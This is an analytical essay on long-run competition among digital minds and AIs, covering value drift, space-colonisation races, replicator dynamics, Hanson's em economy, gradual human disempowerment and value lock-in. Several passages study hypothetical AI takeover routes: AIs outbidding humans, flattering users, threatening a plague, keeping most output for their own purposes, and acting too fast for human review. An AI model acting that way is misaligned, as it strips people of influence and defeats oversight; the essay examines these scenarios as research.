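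Exact copying prevents value drift only in minds that stay the same. While designs are improving quickly, a group that keeps copying an old mind will fall behind one that moves to a better design, so a group that wants to keep up has to accept some risk of value drift. Near technological maturity there would be little left to improve, and the pressure to take that risk should mostly disappear. If competition makes values drift, most of the drift will probably happen during the early period of rapid growth.

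A singleton could end competition with outsiders, but its own departments might still compete for budgets and influence. According to the forum post, a singleton that suppressed all internal competition would risk decaying, while one that allowed it would let selection continue inside. The post overstates the difficulty, because a singleton could choose what to reward. It could promote departments for loyalty as well as results, which nobody can do for competing countries.

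There is also some evidence that human institutions are not very good at pursuing aims of their own. Christiano observes that a company with 10,000 employees may be much smarter than any one of them, but uses most of its influence to pay wages and dividends. He thinks bureaucracies are worse than people or companies at defending themselves and acquiring resources. But a department run by AIs that designed their own successors might be much better at both.

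Checking successors would almost certainly slow a group's growth, but nobody knows whether the reduction would be closer to a tenth or a millionth. The forum post gives a cautious estimate of at least a 30% chance that competition will keep shaping values indefinitely.

### Races that everyone would rather avoid

Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two problems with competition. In one, everybody ends up worse off than they could have been. Two countries might build huge arsenals because each fears the other, although both would prefer to keep small ones and spend the savings elsewhere. In the other, competition favours some values over others even if nobody wastes anything. An agreement that everyone can trust can solve the first problem, because everyone gains from it. It can't solve the second if the winning side has no reason to sign.

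A race to settle space is one of his examples of the first problem. The standard model comes from Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Colonists travel in "seeds" to an "oasis", such as a star, grow there for a while, and then launch seeds of their own. In the model, whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because Hanson thinks nobody could enforce property rights against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

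He also assumes that colonies act independently and want different things, or at least that their wants can change. He further assumes that technology has stopped improving and that the colonists have been expanding for so long that only the fastest are at the frontier.

Let R be the resources a colony has gathered by the time it launches its seeds, after it has paid for the launch equipment. Each seed costs C, so the colony can launch R/C of them. Dust and cosmic rays destroy many seeds on the way. If the colony has to launch A seeds for one to survive the journey, the average number of survivors is

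G = R/(C × A).

If seeds travel a distance x, and the time from one landing to the next is T, the frontier advances at a speed of x/T.

Suppose G is 3 at the frontier, so the colonists triple with each generation while keeping up with everyone else. Some of them could launch a little earlier or aim a little further. They would have fewer than three surviving seeds each, but as long as they had more than one, their descendants would multiply and pull ahead. Those descendants would then be the frontier, and some of them could speed up in the same way. This process stops only when G has fallen to 1, because any group that went faster would then die out.

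At the frontier, all the growth at each oasis therefore goes into replacing the seeds that die on the way to the next one. Colonists would also devote enormous resources to making seeds tougher. If the risk of destruction is the same for every light year, making seeds twice as tough reduces the number needed for one survivor to its square root. If that number were a trillion for ordinary seeds, it would be a million for seeds twice as tough and a thousand for seeds four times as tough.

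In this model, competition can lead to waste even if nobody enjoys it at the beginning. Colonists who keep something back for art or comfort fall behind, while those who spend everything on moving outwards reach the next empty oasis first. The survivors have unusual preferences. They are endlessly patient about investments whose returns keep up with the frontier, but they care less about a return the further behind the frontier it will arrive. Any who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of settling down to build a lasting civilisation.

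Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists would use whatever let them grow quickly and ignore resources that took too long to exploit. He wrote the paper partly because this might explain why astronomers see so many stars that nobody seems to be using.

The model therefore fits Carlsmith's first category only at the start. While colonists still want other things, they would all gain from an agreement to slow down. Once selection has left a frontier of colonists who care mainly about staying in front, slowing down would mean giving up what they care about most. An agreement would have to come early, before the colonists had changed or spread too far apart to talk. Hanson (2008) later makes a similar point, that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial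 era.

Slower colonists with different values might also gain something by following the first wave and using the resources it ignored. Hanson mentions this possibility but says he hasn't considered it much. By his figures, a second wave moving at 79% of the speed of the first would reach about half the volume of space that the first does.

Patient colonists might not have to be slow. They could do whatever the frontier colonists do until they fell too far behind to catch up, and then use the oases they held for what they had wanted from the start. Each probe would only have to carry some extra instructions. If these slowed it by one part in a trillion, a head start of one day would still keep it ahead of a rival without them for about 2.7 billion light years, at nearly the speed of light. Because the universe is expanding, probes can only reach galaxies within some billions of light years,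 so selection would have little time to weed out colonists with such a small disadvantage.

That defence assumes the instructions survive thousands of generations of probes. Error correction could preserve the text, but whoever finally read it would still have to want to follow it. If checking for that takes a lot of resources, the patient colonists will fall behind long before they reach the edge of the accessible universe.

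### Could locust-like values win?

Patience doesn't help against a competitor whose only use for resources is to burn them. Carlsmith imagines beings with locust-like values who arrive in a new galaxy and burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser or a utilitarian wouldn't copy this strategy, even to win, because it would leave them no resources for making paperclips or wellbeing.

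With that advantage, the locusts could leave Earth a thousand years after other colonists and still overtake them within about 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the galaxy. If burning resources made the locusts only 0.1% faster, the others would stay ahead for about a million light years, less than halfway to Andromeda.

However, burning more fuel may barely increase a ship's speed. A ship that can already travel at 99.9% of the speed of light can get only about 0.1% faster. Locusts might save time in other ways, such as building their next fleet more quickly after each landing. Nobody knows how ships would best cross such distances, or how much a galaxy's worth of extra fuel would help, so the claim that locusts would win depends on unknown physics and engineering.

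The locusts' share also depends on whether they could conquer settled places. The commenter who gave an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space concludes that doing nothing about locusts would lose perhaps 20% of the future's expected value. That estimate seems too simple, since locusts could still reach most empty galaxies first even if nobody could conquer settled ones. But if they were no faster than anyone else, they might get only a modest share even if attackers had the advantage.

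Carlsmith admits that the example is "a little cheat-sy", because he is free to pick whichever rival would do best. Real competition might never produce such a rival. Nobody would have an obvious reason to build a pure locust, although somebody might build one by mistake or out of malice.

A more gradual route is easier to believe. Money, territory and speed are useful for almost any goal, and somebody who comes to love them for their own sake won't be tempted to stop accumulating and spend them. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that the first locusts would therefore be half-locusts, and Carlsmith agreed that competition could push values further in that direction. But this pressure is strong only when such people are hard to imitate. A patient rival who can reliably save for a million years loses nothing by planning to stop eventually. If she can't trust herself or her successors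 to keep to the plan, somebody who loves growth for its own sake will have an advantage.

### Handicaps that people already have

Humans could lose influence to AIs simply by investing less. Most people spend most of their income on their own lives, while an AI might invest everything in the future. In Christiano's example, an AI with 1% of the world's resources invests all of them, and humans with the other 99% invest a tenth of theirs. The AI has then invested 1% of the world's resources and the humans 9.9%, which gives the AI about 9% of all long-term influence.

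Christiano expects this to happen only once. If people put a tenth of their wealth in a fund and reinvested all its returns, the fund would grow as fast as the AI's wealth, and they could live on the rest. A majority could also tax savers to recover some of the loss. But people would have to leave the fund alone for a very long time. If they withdrew money whenever they wanted a better life, the AI's share would keep rising.

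The need to protect people is another handicap. Biological humans need food and clean air, and they can catch diseases. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and an AI that serves humans couldn't ignore the threat. But machines also depend on complicated infrastructure, so the paperclip AI might sometimes be the more vulnerable side. Christiano thinks people could survive in storage if they had to, though most would hate the idea. Digital people are much easier to protect because they can keep backups in many places.

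This doesn't depend on whether humans can still do useful work. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, the parents decide what it is for, and the children only need to be safe. He is confident that biological humans will eventually be uncompetitive in almost all kinds of work, but AIs could do that work on their behalf. Humans would then be like the children, and having to protect them would be the disadvantage.

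Moral rules are a less certain disadvantage. A paperclip maximiser might be willing to lie, cheat and steal while its rivals refuse. The most effective strategy might also involve tyranny or a great deal of suffering, which would make it less attractive to those who consider such things bad. But a reputation for honesty helps people find partners, and those with bad values can also have rules that limit what they do. Whether moral rules are a disadvantage overall depends on how often cheats get caught, which could change a lot when minds can inspect each other.

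Someone in Carlsmith's audience thought competition might reward goodness, as markets do when they give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to people in proportion to their money. Two unconscious machines, one seeking staples and the other paperclips, could trade with each other perfectly well. Consumers with good values would benefit from such a market only as long as they could pay.

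A minority might also gain power by threatening everyone else. Christiano imagines a world where 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another. The 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The same threat wouldn't win the majority more than the 99% they already have. He has no strong view about how serious this problem is but could imagine it being a big deal. The threat works only if even a small group could use a weapon that destructive, and if the majority believes the threat but failed to disarm the group in time.

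He worries less about groups that accept a high risk of disaster to grow faster. He thinks it is much easier to cause human extinction on purpose than by accident, so reckless groups add fairly little to the danger from those who actually want to kill everyone. He adds that this could change, because it depends on which technologies exist.

AIs with simple goals might also find it easier to work together. Two of them could write down a compromise between their goals and build a single successor to pursue it. Humans who don't yet know what they want can't do that, so their 99 groups might remain separate and less efficient. Christiano suggests that the groups pool their resources and hold a lottery to decide which of them will eventually control the whole pool. Each group would have the same influence on average as before, and all of them would gain from working on a larger scale. People would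 be hard to persuade if losing meant living under values they hated, but he thinks the lottery could work among groups that trust each other to behave decently.

### Do some values spread or act faster?

An AI that does whatever its owner wants has a weakness that a paperclip maximiser lacks, because a rival can change the AI's behaviour by changing the owner's mind. The owner could guard against this by refusing to speak to anyone outside a carefully controlled room. Christiano thinks people would mind this much more than having to protect themselves physically, since they want to go on talking to each other.

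Persuasion would favour particular values only if some were easier to convince people of than others. If AIs could convince people of anything equally well, every side could easily copy the strategy of using them. Christiano suggests that a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, might be easier to promote than a subtle one. But simple ideologies also compete with one another, and people who already hold one may be hard to convert. Whether simplicity helps or hurts, and by how much, depends on facts about psychology that nobody knows, especially for minds whose designers could make them harder to persuade.

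Careful thought takes time, and Carlsmith fears that those who skip it could win even if they are making a mistake by their own standards. Someone might adopt a strategy that causes immense suffering because they never asked whether it would, though they would have been horrified if they had. A commenter on the talk adds that a race to launch probes would disadvantage people who want to reflect first.

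If nobody else is racing to settle space, colonists lose little by waiting. Christiano notes that our decisions might change the date of space settlement by decades, while the astronomical events that matter take billions of years. In a race, those decades could determine who reaches most of the galaxy first. Colonists could avoid much of this loss by launching early and deliberating afterwards. Their probes would claim places and wait for instructions, which is what Christiano means by flexible influence.

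This wouldn't help anyone who needed to decide whether to launch at all. If people later concluded that they should have left most of the universe alone, they couldn't easily call back probes travelling at nearly the speed of light. They would also have to trust the probes to obey orders that might arrive thousands of years later. Whether the probes would obey again depends on how many resources it takes to keep distant successors loyal.

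A majority can respond to most of these problems without copying anybody, because, as Christiano points out, it can stop a minority from doing something harmful. Carlsmith expects that the best futures would need a good deal of this, perhaps including a ban on creating beings with locust-like values, but the idea frightens him. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The authorities would have to judge which new minds might become dangerous while those minds were still weak, and they could easily be wrong or use the power for their own benefit. They would also have to act before the first ships left, since nobody could enforce the ban on colonists who already had a head start.

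## Would a world of many value systems settle down, and could anyone understand it?

If each value system is a handicap in some situations and an advantage in others, several could share power for a very long time. Whether such a world counts as stable depends on what has to stay the same.

The shares of power could settle, as when several powers divide the galaxy by treaty and none ever gains on the others. This kind of equilibrium also counts as value lock-in.

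The rules could also stay the same while the shares change. For example, parties in a parliament may win and lose seats for centuries under one constitution, and property law can outlast every firm that relies on it.

The amount of variety could also stay constant while the value systems themselves change. A forest might contain about a hundred species of tree for a very long time, even as some die out and others arrive. Carlsmith suggests that a highly competitive world could be like this, with beings who keep adopting new strategies, as in an ecosystem. Anyone who cared about one particular set of values couldn't count on its survival there, even if the world looked stable from outside.

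### Three value systems that beat one another in a circle

If values had a single ranking from most to least competitive, the most competitive would eventually displace all the others. Carlsmith doubts that such a ranking exists. He points out that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and that A can beat B while B beats C and C beats A.

Suppose conquerors, traders and fortress-builders share a world. Conquerors beat traders by seizing whatever the traders leave unprotected. Traders, who don't spend money on walls, outgrow fortress-builders. Fortress-builders beat conquerors, who wear themselves out in failed attacks.

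Biologists study contests like this with the replicator equation. In words, a group's share of the population grows when the group does better than average and shrinks when it does worse, and the size of the difference sets the speed. If a group has share x and success f, and average success is f̄, then

dx/dt = x(f − f̄).

A win adds an amount a to a group's success, and a loss subtracts b. Groups meet in proportion to their shares, which are x for conquerors, y for traders and z for fortress-builders. Success is then ay − bz for conquerors, az − bx for traders and ax − by for fortress-builders.

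For example, suppose a and b are both 1, and the shares are 50% conquerors, 30% traders and 20% fortress-builders. The conquerors score 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, the traders 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the fortress-builders 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The average score, weighted by share, is zero. The fortress-builders are the smallest group but grow fastest, because there are so many conquerors for them to beat. Once fortress-builders become common, traders will recover at their expense, and then conquerors will recover at the traders' expense.

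The product xyz measures how balanced the world is. It is largest when each group has a third and falls to zero if any group dies out. According to the equation, the product grows at the rate

(a − b) × (1 − 3(xy + yz + zx)).

The second bracket is zero when the shares are equal and positive otherwise, so everything depends on whether a is larger than b:

| Gain from a win compared with cost of a loss | Long-run result | Change in a small swing after one full cycle |
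|---|---|---|
| Win gains 10% more | Shares spiral in to a third each | 16% smaller |
| Equal | Shares cycle for ever | None |
| Loss costs 10% more | Shares swing ever wider | 19% larger |

If gains and losses were exactly equal, each group in the example would keep moving between about 18% and 52% of the total. In a real world, they would be unlikely to stay exactly equal for long.

If groups lose more from a defeat than they gain from a win, each group eventually comes close to extinction. Suppose they lose twice as much. Once the swings are wide, one group at a time makes up nearly the whole population, and each period of dominance lasts about twice as long as the one before. If one group falls to a thousandth of the population at its lowest point, the next to decline falls to about a millionth, and the one after that to about a trillionth.

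In the model, no group's share ever reaches zero, but in a real population a share of one trillionth may mean that the group has no members left. If the traders died out while the conquerors ruled, the fortress-builders would take over for good, because only the traders could have beaten them. This lock-in would happen without anyone having planned it.

Wars usually destroy more than the winners gain, so a world that settled its disputes by war would probably resemble the bottom row. Commercial competition might resemble the top row, if a firm that wins customers with a better product gains more than its rival loses. These are guesses, because nobody can measure a and b for societies that don't exist.

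The equation also leaves out the possibility that digital minds could copy each other's strategies, as Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption requires. A utilitarian could trade in one century and build defenses in the next, in which case each strategy's share would cycle while each value system's share stayed the same. Value systems would rise and fall with strategies only if they tied their holders to particular ones, as pacifism does by ruling out conquest.

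Digital minds could also plan ahead. Conquerors who understood the circle would have good reason to spare some traders, since only traders can keep the fortress-builders down. That might stop the swings before any group died out.

### Why early accidents might last

Competition could lead different worlds to different results, because the best strategy depends on what everybody else is doing. The 2022 forum post on continuing competition concludes that there may be many Nash equilibria, which are situations where nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy.

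Suppose digital minds can choose between two legal codes, and a contract works only if both sides use the same one. A contract is worth 3 to each side under the better code and 2 under the worse one. If a share p of the population uses the better code, its users can expect 3p from a random partner, while users of the worse code can expect 2(1 − p). The better code therefore spreads to everyone if p starts above 40%, and the worse code spreads to everyone if p starts below 40%.

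An early war, or one popular piece of contract software, could make that difference. Competition would then keep the result in place, because anyone who switched alone would lose nearly all their partners.

The forum post cites a precedent in biology. Living things still carry many traits of ancestors from hundreds of millions of years ago, although competition has been fairly harsh the whole time. This is evidence that many effects of history can persist under competition. But evolution must make small changes to existing bodies, while people can agree to make a large change together. Sweden, for example, switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on a single day in 1967. Digital minds that were good at making agreements might escape a bad equilibrium in the same way, unless those who benefited from it refused.

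This kind of inheritance is weaker than lock-in. We might expect our distant descendants to keep many of our features, even if we can't say which ones.

The pressure to accept value drift should ease once few new mind designs are left to find. In an appendix labelled as pure speculation, the forum post suggests that unclaimed territory also adds to this pressure. Groups near it have a lot to gain from reckless expansion, but where resources are fixed, the average group can only replace itself, so it gains less from being reckless.

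### What would make a world inscrutable?

A stable world could still be impossible for people to understand, and one possible reason is complexity. Meteorologists know the physical laws behind the weather and can confidently say that July will be warmer than January, but they can't forecast a particular afternoon two months ahead. Similarly, with four or more groups, the replicator equation can produce chaos, where tiny differences in the starting shares eventually lead to very different results. An observer might know that all the groups would survive but not which would be largest in a thousand years.

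The minds that run the world might instead be too fast or too alien for people to follow. Minds that think a thousand times faster than people would have 19 years of experience in a week. A human official who reviewed their work every Monday would see some decisions that, for those minds, were almost two decades old. Summaries would help only if the official could trust whoever wrote them.

There might also be nobody in charge. Economists can explain why rents rise in a growing city, but a tenant who wants to complain can't find a person who decided they should. People might understand how such a system works and still be unable to change it.

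Honest advisers could help people understand minds that are too fast to follow, but they couldn't make a chaotic system predictable. If nobody is in charge, people would need a new institution with the power to make decisions.

### Hanson's case that people could understand it

Hanson thinks economists can say a lot about a world of digital minds before it exists. *The Age of Em* assumes that ems arrive and transform the economy, then uses standard theories from the physical and social sciences to work out what would follow.

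In this picture, employers who can copy any willing worker will copy the best ones. As in Shulman's unregulated market, wages then fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em, so most ems have to work most of the time. Hanson told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans, each of whom would have a huge clan of copies.

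According to *The Age of Em*, employers would usually copy whole teams together and delete most of the copies after a short task. These temporary copies, or "spurs", would last a few hours. Ems who lasted longer might have useful careers that felt about a century long. At the speed Hanson considers typical, a thousand times human speed, such a career would take about five weeks.

Hanson also expects ems to crowd into a few very dense cities, and their speed helps explain why. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway around the Earth. To an em running at a thousand times human speed, that would feel like more than a minute, and a reply would take as long again. Across a city 30 kilometres wide, the delay would feel like a tenth of a second.

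Biological humans would all have to retire. As a group they would be rich and quickly getting richer, and they would have most of the Earth's surface to themselves, at least for a while.

The claim about wages is the strongest part of this, since it depends only on cheap copying and open competition. It would also apply to designed minds that sold their labour. But we can't infer from it which clans would end up with power, or for how long. Hanson offers a picture of the world "at least for a while", so even a perfect forecast of that period wouldn't show that it would settle into a lasting equilibrium. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, mentions possible conflicts between rival cities, between fast and slow ems, and between rich and poor clans.

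Karnofsky finds the book fascinating but "overly specific", and doesn't expect a real world of digital people to have much in common with it. Hanson quotes this in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* and complains that Karnofsky doesn't name any specific errors. But Karnofsky can reasonably expect errors without identifying them. If a forecast makes 20 independent claims and each is 90% likely, there is only a 12% chance that all of them are true. About 18 of the 20 should still be right, though, so this doesn't justify expecting the real world to have little in common with the book. A better reason is his view that digital people may soon be quite different from present-day humans.

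Caplan makes a more specific objection on Econlib (2016). Hanson often infers how ems will behave from how humans behave, but employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group of humans. Caplan expects them to choose humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, who would serve without complaint. He concludes that most of Hanson's detail is roughly the opposite of what would happen, and in another Econlib post he calls it silly to discuss ems' love lives and religion. If he is right, Hanson has described the wrong society, but em society would still be predictable, and might even be easier to predict because the workers would be so alike.

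Even the claim about wages is imprecise. McCluskey (2016), in a review also titled *The Age of Em*, asks whether wages close to subsistence would be 50% above it or 1%. At 50%, an em could cover her living costs with two thirds of her working time and have the rest for herself, but at 1% she would have almost nothing to spare. McCluskey also thinks a small change to Hanson's assumptions about how easily engineers can alter brains could lead to superhuman minds, perhaps even ones made from emulated bonobos.

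*Alexander on Age of Em* reports that the blogger Scott Alexander accepts nearly all of Hanson's claims about what would happen if cheap ems were the next big change, but disagrees with him about how likely that is. If designed minds come first, as Karnofsky expects, Hanson's inferences from human habits become much less reliable.

### Could people lose track of their own economy?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their understanding of society and their influence over it without any AI seizing power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology needs enough living followers to spread it. If AI could fill all these roles better, institutions would have less reason to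 serve people.

The argument starts from things that people have observed and extends them to a world that nobody has seen:

| Area | Observed | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century | Workers' share falls towards zero, and AIs make most decisions about spending |
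| Government | States that live on oil money depend less on their citizens and tend to respond to them less | States that live on taxes from AI companies behave in the same way |
| Culture | People already use AI to make songs, pictures and stories, and some treat chatbots as friends | AIs make culture largely for each other, and it changes too fast for people to follow |

Competition would drive the change. A company that made a human approve every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide. People would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would leave employers with fewer skilled humans and more reason to use AI. Governments that kept humans in their armies and offices would worry about falling behind those that didn't.

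In the milder outcome, people would become richer but matter less. Most economic activity might go into building computers for calculations that no human understood. AIs might write laws that were easy for other AIs to apply, and citizens would have to ask an AI what the law was. In the worse outcome, AIs would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford food.

Trying to fix one problem could make another worse. If people could no longer earn wages, the government might support them with money from AI companies. But they would then rely for their income on a government that no longer needed them.

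The American figures show that people are central to the economy now, but not what would happen if they weren't. Oil states are the closest thing to a real test. They may understate the danger, because they have still needed human officials and soldiers. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government doesn't automatically stop listening to its citizens when it gets another source of income.

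For culture, Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. So a pattern of behaviour can spread partly through machines, although Sydney did little harm and people did much of the spreading.

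### Would the owners lose control too?

*Gradual Disempowerment* is least convincing when it argues that people who lost their wages would also lose their wealth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people would still own the companies and machines. If AIs earned no wages, all income would go to the owners. If AIs did earn wages, copying might push their pay down to the cost of running them, much as in Hanson's em economy, or governments could tax it heavily. Owners would still be customers, so AIs would have a reason to make goods and culture that people liked.

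Owners might not need to understand much either. Many shareholders know almost nothing about how their companies work but still receive the profits. An economy could do what its owners wanted even if they couldn't understand it at all.

This helps only those who own something. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that power will end up with a small group of people, and estimates that, if engineers solve the alignment problem, this is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power. One suggested remedy is for governments to tax AI and give the money to everyone, on the condition that they invest it and spend only the returns.

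Wealth might not protect its holders forever. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. But an aristocrat who had invested in factories might have done much better, and a good AI adviser would presumably tell owners to make the equivalent investment.

A few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. If truthful AIs warned them that they were about to lose everything, they would have a strong reason to make a deal. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes how this could fail. Customers might prefer AIs that flattered them, and companies might stop selling models that were honest about awkward subjects. People might come to believe that AIs deserved to spend resources on their own projects. Rival governments might be unable to check each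 other's AIs, because neither would let the other inspect its code and data. In the end, an owner might have to use AIs that kept more than 99% of their output for their own purposes.

The author finds this story coherent but not very likely. AIs have to be accurate on questions where customers can check the answers, and the habit might carry over to questions where they can't. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people could get honest advice on things they couldn't check themselves. With such advice, they could manage in an economy they didn't understand, as patients do with a good doctor, but without it they might not even notice their influence shrinking.

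Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as political opposition. People also react to what they think is coming. A sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Fear of AI could similarly cause serious conflict long before AI could run the economy.

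Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence voters and governments. Neither side has measured whether public resistance or corporate influence would be stronger. But if Jedlička is right, a steady loss of human power is less likely, and the future is harder to predict, because it could depend on particular political movements and how people happened to interpret events.

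## Would a future ruled by one set of values be worth wanting?

A future ruled by one set of values looks more attractive when the alternative is a world that nobody can understand or steer. If one group won an early decisive advantage, or if everyone with power held the same values for the next million years, somebody's wishes would at least shape events. How good such a future would be depends mostly on whose values ruled and whether anyone could still correct them.

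An early winner could prevent wars and ban the most destructive weapons, but leave later generations to decide everything else. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses the word "viatopia" for a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future without knowing in advance what that would be. He thinks it would probably have very little risk of permanent catastrophe, room for many moral views, and careful ways of making major decisions. A winner could protect such a society from everyone else, but people would have to trust the winner not to change its mind.

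A value lock-in that all the major powers agreed to after long debate would be fairer than one imposed by conquest. But the powers could all be making the same mistake, and most of the minds who had to live with the result would not exist yet.

### What if the ruling values are wrong?

Slavery is a standard example of how wrong a whole society can be. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write that most people since the invention of farming have lived amid some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid social ranks. Often it wasn't obvious, even to the victims, that these things were wrong. If a Roman emperor had been able to fix his society's values with loyal digital minds, slavery might still be legal, and the officials enforcing it would see nothing wrong with it.

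People today may be making mistakes just as bad. Factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now supplies more than 70 billion land animals a year for slaughter. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the animals' suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People who disagree about animals probably see a different catastrophe. Opponents of abortion count over 70 million deaths a year, many religious people think most of humanity follows the wrong faith, and socialists object to extreme inequality. These views can't all be right, but if any of them is, most people now tolerate something terrible, and a lock-in might preserve it.

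Toby Ord's *The Precipice* describes three kinds of permanent dystopia. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the world they have, but people can't coordinate to change it. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes its wishes on everybody else. In a desired dystopia, people are misguided in wanting the world they have, which falls far short of what they could have achieved.

A bad ruler with an early decisive advantage would probably begin with an enforced dystopia. Engineers could turn it into a desired one by designing each new generation of minds to approve of the regime. Fewer people would then be miserable under it, but nobody would be left to object. Even a well-meant lock-in could produce an undesired dystopia. For example, an institution's founders might order its digital staff to enforce a charter forever, change their minds a century later, and find that the staff won't let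 them amend it.

The loss of objectors matters because past reforms often depended on them. Mistreated people protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do any of this, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. Designers could make digital minds that never complained about their work and even enjoyed it. A regime could therefore do something terrible even if all its subjects were content.

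### Why good futures might be a narrow target

In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a powerful mind that has nearly all of our values but lacks boredom, so it repeats a single, highly optimised experience until the end of time. Another mind might want the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but not care whether it had really done so. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so nobody would enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible. He concludes that losing just one part of human values can make the future worthless, although not every loss would.

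One could object that judging the future by human values is parochial, since future minds might find great value in things we can't appreciate. Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures. But he thinks the wish for such a galaxy is itself a human value, so a mind that wants only paperclips would have no reason to create one.

Yudkowsky's argument applies most strongly to designed minds. A brain emulation would get bored because the person it was copied from did, unless somebody edited it. The argument also supports a fairly limited kind of lock-in. Yudkowsky wants the future to inherit our "morals and metamorals", which include the standards we use to criticise and revise our moral opinions. Someone could preserve those standards without locking in people's current moral opinions.

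Moorhouse and MacAskill go further and argue that even a future that everyone in it approves of could lose most of its possible value. They measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles. Extinction counts as 0, and a best feasible future, which humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well, counts as 1. A future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is as good as a 50–50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction. They call anything above 0.5 "mostly great".

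They then describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. If extinction is worth 0 and some better future is worth 1, then a gamble with a 60% chance of the better future and a 40% chance of extinction is worth 0.6. The gamble is better than the common-sense utopia if the utopia is worth less than that, even though giving up the utopia on those odds seems mad.

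A utopia like this could go badly wrong without its inhabitants noticing:

- It might have the wrong population. If every additional happy life makes the world better, a hundred billion people may be a tiny fraction of what was possible. But if only very good lives do, filling the galaxy with mildly happy minds would be a terrible waste.
- It might give digital minds too few rights and treat them as property. It might also give them full voting rights, after which they would soon outnumber humans, and whatever is distinctively valuable about human life might disappear.
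- It might misunderstand wellbeing. Machines in constant bliss would be ideal if only pleasure matters and nearly worthless if a good life also needs friendship and knowledge.
- It might care too little about later generations. If a government discounted wellbeing by 2% a year, one happy life today would count for as much as about 400 million in a thousand years' time.

There is often no safe choice here, because what one moral view recommends would be a disaster on another.

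### How one mistake could lose most of the value

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future might be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. In their toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The average factor is always 0.5, but the product gets smaller as the number of factors grows:

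| Number of factors | Average value of the future | Chance that it exceeds half the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 15% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 1 in 270 million |

If four factors are perfect and the fifth is 0.03, the future is worth only 3% of the maximum.

These results depend on multiplying the five factors. If value were their average instead, a typical future would be worth half the maximum, and one mistake could reduce value by at most a fifth of the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication partly by comparing the future to a person's life. Someone with good health, friends and plenty of money who suffers from severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to the median person than to someone for whom everything is going well. That seems plausible for depression, but many other problems, such as a bad knee,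 don't spoil the rest of a person's life. Perhaps only some moral mistakes would spoil the rest of the future's value.

The model also assumes that success on one question doesn't make success on the others more likely. That would probably be false under a single ruler, whose habits of thought would affect every decision. If all five factors always had the same value, the average future would be worth 17% of the maximum instead of 3%, and the chance of exceeding half the maximum would rise to 13%. This gives some support to having one wise authority, but many groups could get the same benefit by sharing good methods of reasoning. Even with all five factors equal, the future has a 40% chance of being worth less than 1% of the maximum.

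Getting one question permanently right would have limited benefit. If five independent factors multiply together, fixing one at its best value doubles the average outcome, but only from about 3% to 6% of the best possible value. Fixing it close to zero would lose nearly all the value, however well later generations handle the other factors.

### Are some moral views easier to satisfy?

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view "easygoing" if many possible futures come close to the best one, and "fussy" if very few do. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing without limit, is fussy. By its measure, even a perfect civilisation that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A regime that stayed on Earth to keep its values stable would do far worse, even if its values were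 otherwise perfect.

On this view, how each galaxy was used would also matter enormously, because the best experiences may be many times better than ordinary good ones. In one survey, more than half of respondents said the most intense experience of their lives was at least twice as intense as the second most intense. This is weak evidence about galaxies, since it comes from human memories and covers a small range of possible minds.

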